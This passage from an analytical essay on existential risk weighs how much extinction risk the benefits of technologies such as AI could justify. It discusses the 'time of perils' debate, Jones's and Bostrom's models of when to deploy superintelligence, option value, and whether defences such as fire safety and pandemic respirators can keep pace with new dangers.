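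He mentions only in a footnote that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. Some readers of Harris objected that this is the main reason many people expect the danger to end. Another reader replied that the idea is unproven and would need its own paper. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave a more general reason for hope. Once people have discovered nearly all possible technology, new inventions will stop surprising them, and they can build defences against every known danger. He put the chance that some threat has no workable defence at perhaps 20 per cent. His argument about the very long run is sensible, but it gives no reason to expect the dangerous period to be short.

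Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and it could not have lasted that long if the risk had been 20 per cent per century. If the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently. A participant in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online discussion of an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, reasoned that a later fall would be no more surprising than a permanently high level. Another replied that the risk might go up and down, or keep rising as technology improves. We cannot tell from past survival which of these is right, because the danger comes from powers that earlier people did not have.

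Richard Yetter Chappell and Thorstad disagree about how much evidence is needed for the idea of a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that even a 1 per cent chance of this would make the expected stakes high, so it would be a mistake to call the idea "probably false" and leave it out of the calculation. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) answers that even 1 per cent needs a justification. The versions of the idea with the highest stakes combine several claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for perhaps a million years. He says people can invent any number of dramatic futures, such as one where everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them deserve a probability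 close to zero. Chappell replied that the carols are far less credible than a time of perils, and that he used 1 per cent only to illustrate how expected value works.

Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on how safe the later period would be. In the bottom row of the table, reducing the risk by a tenth is worth 160v if the danger lasts two centuries. A 1 per cent chance of that future adds about 1.6v. This is 16 times the 0.1v in the simple model, so it clearly matters, but it is not astronomical. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the same 1 per cent chance would add about 160v. People who rely on enormous figures therefore need a reason to believe that the later period would be extraordinarily safe for a very long time, not just that the danger will fall.

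The expected future can be vast even if the risk falls gradually. Suppose the risk is one in two in the first century, one in three in the second, one in four in the third, and so on. A commenter on Chappell's essay first objected that a vast future requires implausibly tiny risks, but withdrew the objection on noticing that even this slow a decline makes the expected future infinitely long. But if each century is worth the same, expected value accumulates so slowly that the first billion years add up to less than 16 centuries' worth. The stakes become enormous only if later centuries are also much more valuable than the present one.

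### Benefits that last

Smallpox eradication is a good counterexample to the claim in premise 3 that people must keep sustaining benefits. The disease killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared it eradicated. Children no longer need routine vaccination against it, so the benefit continues with very little further work. Somebody could still undo this achievement, because laboratories in the United States and Russia hold samples of the virus, but guarding two collections is much easier than treating an epidemic every year.

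In the simple model, a lasting benefit of this kind raises the value of every future century. If the risk is 1 per cent a century, an improvement of 1 per cent in all future centuries is worth about as much as one century, so it would justify a one-off risk of almost 1 per cent.

The same improvement does much less to justify a lasting danger. It would offset a permanent rise in the risk from 1 per cent to at most about 1.01 per cent a century. If the risk rose to 1.1 per cent, every century would have to become about 10 per cent better to compensate. Part of the asymmetry remains because extinction would also end the benefit of eradication, even though the premise that all benefits need constant upkeep is wrong.

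Technologies that lower other existential risks are a stronger counterexample. If an invention cut the risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent a century, the value of the future would rise from 99v to 199v, without making any single century better. Such an invention could be worthwhile even if it created some risk, so long as it removed more than it added.

As an example, Trammell defends an argument by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that a donation to the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth does more than twice as much long-term good as the best ordinary charity does in the short term. Another participant in the discussion Mathers began objected that asteroid monitoring will protect very little if artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe within a few decades.

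The objection is correct about how much the other risks matter. If the risks stayed at Ord's figures every century, permanently removing all natural risk would raise the value of the future from 5v to about 5.004v. If the human-made risk were as low as the natural one, at 1 in 10,000 a century, removing the natural risk would add 5,000v. Protection against one danger is therefore worth much more when people have dealt with the others. Trammell's argument may still succeed with a gain of only about 0.004v, because asteroid monitoring is cheap.

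Good institutions might last as well. MacAskill and Assadi use the term "lock-in" for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. For example, an advanced AI system might enforce a constitution indefinitely, keeping copies of itself and checking them for changes to its goals. If groups of people settle different star systems that are easy to defend, the first division of territory might also be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

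If institutions can be made permanent, a single decision could improve or ruin every later century. An institution that made the whole future 5 per cent better would be worth a one-time extinction risk of up to about 4.8 per cent. But a tyrant could use the same means that would make a good constitution permanent. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who holds power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and then obtains AI that makes the regime permanent. Because a mistake in a permanent institution might be impossible to correct, there is good reason to make even promising arrangements easy to revise.

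### Whether survival is most of what matters

The argument usually treats the future as something that people either keep or lose. This would be a fair simplification if every surviving civilisation ended up nearly as good as possible. No technology could then improve the future much, B would stay close to 1, and the chance of survival would be almost all that mattered.

Bostrom's Maxipok rule suits such a world. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule works only if nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless, an assumption they call Dichotomy. To test it, they imagine that terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, with a 1 per cent chance of doing so this century. A strong world government would remove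 the risk, but it would permanently lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable. Following Maxipok means choosing the government. But the future is worth 95 per cent of its full value with the government and an expected 99 per cent without it, so the government is the worse choice.

MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of Dichotomy. People who survive for long enough might all discover what is good and pursue it, but a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care. If value has a low upper limit, most decent futures might come close to it, but there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get. The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, making anything less almost worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups may divide up the future's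 resources. If a third of the groups used their share in the best way, the result would be neither near-best nor near-worthless.

This is a convincing case against a strict version of Dichotomy, but a weaker version may be enough for many decisions. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter presentation of the same argument, pointed out that Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. The commenter also suggested that most bad kinds of lock-in would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would be part of following Maxipok.

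If surviving futures do vary widely, the single-gamble formula can favour either taking or refusing the gamble. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, suggests that people who survive will probably achieve only a small fraction of what they could. If that fraction were a tenth, a technology that secured the best possible future would make the future ten times as valuable, and by the formula the gamble would be worth taking even at a risk of extinction of up to 90 per cent. Before taking such a gamble, people should look for ways to improve the future that don't risk ending it, such as better institutions.

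Some futures in which humanity survives could also be worse than extinction. The formula gives the worst outcome a value of zero, but a permanent world of great suffering would have negative value. If the bad outcome were as bad as the ordinary future is good, a technology that doubled the value of the future would be worth a risk of at most one in three, instead of one in two.

Maxipok has a practical advantage that these calculations leave out. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

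## How much risk the benefits can justify

By the single-gamble formula, a technology that multiplies the value of the future by B is worth a risk of extinction of up to 1 − 1/B. Many of the benefits people expect from powerful technology are economic, so B depends on how much better life gets as people get richer. Doubling the income of a family that lives on $1,000 a year might pay for enough food and a doctor, while doubling a millionaire's income changes much less. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar does less good than the one before.

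The acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast extra wealth loses its value. If it never did, making everyone ten times richer would make life ten times as good, and a 90 per cent risk would be acceptable under the formula. But if people already had 86 per cent of the well-being that any amount of money could bring, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 14 per cent.

### When to stop

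The economist Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagined an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, about five times the American rate over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody. People choose how long to run the AI and then switch it off. If they survive, they keep their new standard of living forever. Jones chose a very high growth rate to be generous about AI's possible benefits, and he called his risk figures "completely made up".

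To decide whether to run the AI for another year, people have to compare extra consumption with a chance of death. Jones used a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1 per cent chance of death from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 per cent. The gain and the loss both last forever and affect the same people, so population size and the discount rate don't affect the comparison.

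People should therefore switch the AI on. As they get richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. A year of life comes to be worth seven years of consumption, then eight. When it reaches ten, another year of AI costs as much as it brings, and people should stop. If v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption c, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, they should stop when

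v(c) = g/δ.

How soon this happens depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. With today's consumption set at 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The 55-fold growth takes 40 years here, with about a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

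If γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and stays below 7 however much consumption grows. Then v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent.

| γ | Consumption when people stop (today = 1) | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year of use costs 12 per cent of a year's consumption and brings a gain of only 10 per cent, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. With γ at 1, doubling the risk cuts the best length of use from 40 years to zero. Nobody can estimate the risk of a new technology that precisely, so the model cannot be used to judge whether a real system is safe enough. It is more useful for finding out which unknowns matter most.

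Jones finds the results for γ above 1 more believable, and much of the economic literature uses such values. But people's choices about money today are weak evidence about how they would feel with 55 times as much. The upper limit of 7 also assumes that new technology only provides more consumption. If it made possible kinds of life that no amount of money can buy now, the limit might be much higher.

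Poor people should also accept more risk than rich people. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would gain from switching the AI on even at a yearly extinction risk of 2 per cent, while the richer person should refuse at 1 per cent. Neither can take the risk alone, because extinction would kill them both.

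### Longer lives

Jones also considered an AI that might cure cancer and heart disease. In this version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Successful AI raises growth to 10 per cent, or makes consumption infinite immediately, and it may also halve the death rate. Jones discounted the future at 1 per cent a year after allowing for births. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

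| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies at most a 7.1 per cent risk of extinction. Infinite consumption raises well-being only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would slowly have brought people most of that gain anyway. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

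Longer lives justify much more risk than higher consumption does, because their value has no such ceiling. A second century of life can be as good as the first, but someone who already has a million dollars gains much less from another million. Halving the death rate cuts the combined rate of death and discounting from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year, which raises discounted life expectancy from 50 to about 67 years. That makes the future a third more valuable, so the single-gamble formula allows a risk of 25 per cent. Jones's own formula, with γ at 2, allows about 26 per cent for halving the death rate without any extra growth, compared with 4.9 per cent for fast growth alone.

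Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate far enough, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption (again with γ at 2) fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because people would be risking a more valuable future. But if the AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the figure from 30 to 91 per cent.

The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean the population grows faster forever, and the model counts the extra people as a benefit. He also gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and the highest acceptable risk is 50 per cent. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept either figure.

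Jones also points out that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people, like Parfit, think losing everybody is much worse, so they should accept less risk than the table allows. Jones leaves out the possibility of making the AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* to allow for pauses and safety work. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

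### Whether growth can make people safer

In Jones's model, people who refuse the AI face no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stagnation is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Further development might then reduce the risk, either because people invent protections sooner or because they get rich enough to spend more on safety.

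Suppose the world has nuclear weapons but no good protection against them, and the risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent a year until someone develops it. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, so that it takes 50 years, the total falls to 9.5 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Up to that rate, faster growth reduces the total risk as well as making people richer.

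This reasoning works for what Bostrom calls state risks, which are dangers that last as long as the world stays in a certain condition. It doesn't work for a danger that comes from taking a particular step, such as the first test of a new weapon. People who advance twice as fast still take the same steps, with less time to prepare for each. Speed can also make a state risk worse. If faster progress raised the risk in the example to 0.5 per cent a year, the total over 50 years would be 22 per cent.

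The argument about wealth uses the same diminishing returns as Jones's model. With γ at 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption, so people would give up about twice as large a share of their income to avoid the same risk. This is why the risk in Aschenbrenner's model rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality does the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) reasoned that faster growth would bring the safer period forward.

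Thorstad's objection that the danger may come from technology rather than consumption applies most strongly to Aschenbrenner's early draft. The later versions treat technology as the source of risk. This partly answers Thorstad, because reaching a protection sooner helps wherever the danger comes from. The argument about wealth still depends on money being able to buy some kind of safety.

Somebody also has to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who chooses how much the whole society spends on it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early draft, a commenter pointed out that real governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The draft also acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to safety research diminish rapidly.

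The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks stopping all progress would be safe. It gives much less support to speeding up one dangerous technology, because it concerns growth across the whole economy, including the industries that make people safer.

### The cost of refusing

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a technology could have cured some of them, their deaths are part of the harm of refusing or delaying it. This harm is irreversible too, since a cure that arrives in 2040 can't help someone who died in 2039. A person who opposes the technology because extinction is permanent should also count these deaths.

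Bostrom described a much larger loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The stars are burning energy that a more advanced civilisation could use to support enormous numbers of happy lives. He estimated that trillions of potential lives are lost for every second we delay settling the galaxies around ours. This seems to make speed overwhelmingly important.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of what people could achieve, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up about 1 per cent of it. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible life should therefore accept a delay of up to 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and Bostrom's own estimate was even longer.

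This argument supports delay only if people eventually go ahead with the technology. If they never do, they lose nearly everything it would have made possible. This is why Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A temporary ban is different because people can lift it.

### Existing people and future people

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are alive now, and leaves future generations out. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everybody, would raise their life expectancy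 if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits apply only if the alternative is never to launch. If people can wait for researchers to make the system safer, they should accept much less risk. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, existing people do best if they launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of work would then lower the risk by nearly 2 percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, which roughly cancels the gain.

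Someone who counts all future people would wait much longer. Ordinary deaths hardly affect how long humanity lasts, so the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this danger against the risk of launching. Suppose h is the yearly risk from everything else, r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of launching, and a successful launch removes all other risks. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if people launch when the risk of launching has fallen to h/(h + r). With an h of 0.1 per cent and the same rate of safety progress, that threshold is just under 1 per cent.

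| Risk if launched today | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 42 years |

The waits for existing people come from Bostrom, and the others follow from the formula. The longer waits depend on h, whose value is invented. If other dangers posed a risk of 1 per cent a year, a launch risk of 20 per cent would justify waiting about 8 years instead of 29.

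The row for 20 per cent shows what people disagree about. At current rates, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait. Launching after eight months would carry a 19 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, or about 1.5 billion deaths on average. If only existing people count, these losses are of similar size. But a failed launch would also prevent every later generation from existing, so someone who cares about those generations would think it far worse.

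In Bostrom's model, a discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, although discounting usually makes people more willing to risk the distant future. The centuries of life that existing people hope to gain are mostly far away, so discounting reduces their value more than that of the nearer years people would lose in a disaster. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, so Bostrom argues that a society which gives priority to the worst-off should wait less.

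Bostrom's critics mostly object that he leaves out future people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit wrote that existing people want more than long and healthy lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this focus on existing people correct overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

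One participant defended the focus on existing people by arguing that most people don't care strongly about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, and governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who will live centuries from now. A critic answered that governments do plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Both are probably right, since people seem to care about future generations, but much less than about themselves and their families.

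Even modest concern for later generations makes the best wait before launch much longer. A commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model and assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Existing people could still expect to live about 1,008 more years, compared with 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent. This is the most useful reply because it shows that the case for launching within months depends on giving future people almost no weight.

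Another reply imagines a technology that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years of life. For an average person this is the same gamble as a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies, but hardly anyone would think it acceptable. Killing 97 per cent for certain is arguably the better of the two, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that his simple comparison shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks people should accept. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means a longer average life is not enough to justify a launch.

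The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that a patient can consent to risky surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of humanity before taking such a risk. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people who are already dying might well answer differently.

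Häggström had earlier criticised Bostrom for giving future people so much weight. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Taken literally, that figure could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, just as the 2026 model could justify almost any risk to their descendants. Someone who finds both conclusions unacceptable has good reason to give some weight to both groups and to reject calculations that depend entirely on one.

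### Waiting in order to learn

People can have a reason to wait even if waiting doesn't make a technology safer, because they may find out whether it is dangerous. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for decisions about developing wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but once it builds, it cannot get the valley back. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now called option value. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, showing that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

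Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case it yields 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it causes a permanent loss of 100. Adopting it now is worth

0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

If people wait one period and learn the truth, they can then choose to adopt the technology only if it is safe. They lose the first period's benefit but avoid the disaster, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is better, even though adopting now looks good on average.

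If people learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble a period later with only one period of benefits left. Adopting the technology then is worth 9 − 10 = −1, so they would do better to refuse it and get nothing. Adopting now is worth 8, so it is the best choice. Delay has value here only if people learn something from it and act on what they learn.

An imperfect test may not justify waiting. Suppose a test never rejects a safe technology and catches a dangerous one with probability d. Waiting for the result and adopting the technology only if it passes is worth 10d − 1. This exceeds the value of adopting now, which is 8, only if the test catches more than 90 per cent of dangerous technologies. If it catches 80 per cent, waiting is worth 7, so people should adopt now.

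A larger loss makes information much more valuable. If the disaster would cost 1,000 instead of 100, adopting now is worth −82, so without a test people should refuse the technology. With a test that catches 95 per cent of dangerous technologies, waiting is worth 4, so people can get some of the benefits of a technology they would otherwise have to give up. When the possible loss is as large as extinction, though, even a very good test may leave too much risk.

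Bostrom added safety tests to his model of superintelligence. Researchers don't know at first how risky the system is, and they run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it fails, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. He expects researchers to learn most just after they build a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely, so he favours a short pause at that point. His tests could identify terrible systems but usually couldn't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

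Arrow and Fisher's argument is strongest when waiting does no permanent harm. A preserved valley will still be there next year, but a patient who needs a new treatment may die before then. If deaths during the first period add 2 to the loss from waiting in the original example, waiting and learning the truth is worth 7, and adopting now is again the better choice. Anyone who uses option value to argue for delay therefore has to show that waiting avoids an expected loss greater than everything people lose by waiting.

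Waiting also keeps the choice open only if people can still make it later. Bostrom compares the danger of endless delay to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group of leaders might postpone the launch again. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent but might become permanent. If permanent stagnation were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent was below about 5 per cent. Stagnation seems likely to be less bad than extinction, since people would still be alive and many would have good lives, and in that case the limit would be higher.

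## Whether protection can keep pace with destruction

Delay makes a technology safer only if people use the time well, for instance to build protections. Premise 4 is that protections do not keep pace with new dangers by default. One objection is that whatever strengthens attackers also strengthens defenders. An AI that could help somebody design a disease could help somebody else design a vaccine, and defenders usually have more people and money. Which side gains more depends on the kind of attack, how much each side spends and how long a protection takes to reach everyone.

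### One success against many attempts

People who think attackers have the advantage often point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attempt. If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping a hundred in a row. To raise that to 99 per cent, they would need a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one.

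Some protections work against a whole class of attacks or not at all, so repeated attempts don't always give attackers a better chance. If a vaccine has a 99 per cent chance of protecting everyone against a disease, a hundred attempts to spread that disease are no more likely to succeed than one. Defenders also need to stop an attack at only one of its several stages. A group with an even chance of passing each of five stages would complete about 3 per cent of its plots. Aum Shinrikyo failed at several stages with hardly any interference from the police.

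Defenders can also prepare several layers of protection. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through only one attack in a thousand. Layers that share a power supply or warning system are much weaker, because they can all fail together.

Faster research can leave defenders further behind, even if it speeds up attack and defence equally, because protections still take time to distribute. Suppose researchers discover a new danger every ten years, take three years to invent a protection and need another two to get it to everyone. The world is then unprotected against something half the time. Now suppose all research becomes ten times faster. A new danger appears every year, and inventing a protection takes about four months, but distributing it still takes two years. On average, the world now faces 2.3 dangers without a protection in place. To be exposed only half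 the time again, people would have to invent and distribute each protection within six months.

These numbers are invented, but they show why Nielsen worries about institutions even if AI helps both sides. AI might speed up distribution too, for example by running factories. It would probably do less to speed up lawmaking or persuade reluctant people to accept a vaccine.

### When both sides invest more

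The balance can also change when attackers and defenders increase their efforts equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled this for ground invasions and cyberattacks in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In both cases, they found that growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

An invader can go round a wall that covers half a border, so doubling the wall's length makes it much more than twice as useful. France built the fortifications of the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend them along the border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

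Their cyberattack model concerns flaws in software that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Let N be the total number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defenders find. Each side finds flaws at random, and neither side's discoveries affect the other's. The defenders miss a fraction (N − D)/N of all the flaws, so the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

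A × (N − D)/N.

The table applies this to a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort. The last column, derived from the same assumptions, gives the chance that the attacker knows at least one flaw the defenders have missed.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected number known only to the attacker | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 97.8% |
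| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first the attacker and the defenders mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both sides gives the attacker more to exploit. Once each side has found half the flaws, further effort by both helps the defenders, because they miss fewer of them. When the defenders have found all ten, even an attacker with far more resources has nothing left to exploit.

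The middle column applies to harms that add up, such as thefts of data. The last column matters more for a catastrophe that takes only one successful attack, and it is much less encouraging. Defenders are safe only when they have found all ten flaws. If they have found nine, an equally capable attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of having found the tenth.

Real defenders also face problems that the simple model leaves out. Programmers keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than new ones appear, and users then have to install the repairs. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely find the flaws that defenders find, which would mean that defenders' searches achieve little. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this may be true when effort is low. But if both sides used similar automated tools, they might find many of the same flaws, which would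 favour the defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. First, full protection at any point must defeat an attack there. Second, defenders who invest enough must be able to fully protect every point. Third, below that level of investment, attackers must have gaps to exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed to a meaningful degree if it succeeds at one point, and fail if it fails at every point.

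Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If a warship fires one interceptor at each of ten incoming missiles, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, two missiles get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. The ship could in theory surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, but in practice they would get in one another's way. More missiles on both sides would therefore keep favouring the attacker.

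### Whether the balance usually holds

The historical record gives some support to people who expect defence to keep up. Tabarrok (2023) takes this view in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, citing in part a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend. In a reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe (2024) agrees that the lack of a trend suggests an interesting kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between attack and defence, because they also depend on how often people fight. Nuclear weapons, for example, made attacks far more destructive, but they barely affect a graph of deaths since 1945 because nobody has used them in war since then.

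*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares the fear that attackers will gain a huge advantage to the fear of "peak oil". Many people once predicted that oil shortages would make civilisation collapse. Oil did become expensive, but high prices encouraged people to find more and use less. Cheaper attacks might similarly encourage people to spend more on defence.

Protection can plausibly keep pace with destruction in burglary and most computer crime, because victims survive and buy better protection. Those cases are a poor guide to a danger that could do irreversible harm the first time. People would have to pay for the defence before suffering any loss, which they often find hard to do.

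### Fire and matches

Fire safety is one of the best examples of a successful defence against something cheap, dangerous and available to everyone. Starting a fire is much easier than protecting a city from one. Yet, as Nielsen points out, people solved this by changing buildings, materials and institutions rather than by inventing "safe" matches.

If someone drops a lit match in a modern office, the carpet may not catch fire. If it does, a detector sounds an alarm, sprinklers come on, and fire doors slow the spread while people leave by exits that the building code requires. Firefighters then put out whatever is still burning. The same system protects people whether the fire was an accident or arson.

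Nielsen reports that fire protection costs the United States $300 billion a year, which is more than $900 for every American. He takes the figure from a study of the total cost of fire, so it may include some damage as well as protection. Still, it suggests how much a society will spend on a common danger once it takes that danger seriously.

Nielsen applies the example to AI. He expects unrestricted systems to appear no matter what careful developers do, so he wants much more effort to go into preparing the outside world to withstand misuse.

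His example is good evidence that a society can live with something dangerous that it cannot take away from people. But fires are frequent and usually local, so people have learned from many of them, including some that destroyed large parts of cities. Nobody would be left to improve the rules after a disaster that killed everyone. Governments also restrict explosives, which suggests that even in this case they don't rely entirely on strong buildings.

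### Protecting people from engineered pandemics

*The four pillars* (2025), an essay by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, argues for defences that work against any pathogen. He thinks that developing a vaccine or treatment for each pathogen on a list of the most dangerous ones will not stop a capable attacker, who could choose a pathogen that isn't on the list or modify one that is. The Soviet biological weapons programme tried to make such modifications.

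*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* estimates that more than 95 per cent of biological risk comes from attacks on people, and the rest from attacks on agriculture and the environment. The number of possible pathogens is practically unlimited, but any pathogen that infects people has to enter their bodies through the air they breathe, what they swallow or contact with the skin. Defenders who cover those routes don't have to guess what an attacker will make. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defending against a list of pathogens leaves endless gaps, but there are few enough routes into the body that people might cover them all.

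The four pillars are protective masks, safer buildings, ways to detect an outbreak without knowing the pathogen in advance, and rapid development of medical treatments. The masks are elastomeric respirators, which are reusable and have a tight rubber-like seal. They can be stored for 20 years and reduce the wearer's exposure by about 99%. If an infected person and somebody nearby both wear one, the nearby person's exposure falls by about 99.99%.

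Snyder-Beattie thinks these masks could cost as little as $5 to $10 each. At $10, one for every person on Earth would cost about $80 billion, or $4 billion a year over their 20-year life, excluding distribution. That yearly cost is less than 2 per cent of the yearly cost of fire in the United States. But people have to take masks off to eat, and masks can't protect people while they are stored in distant warehouses, so they would mainly provide time to set up other defences.

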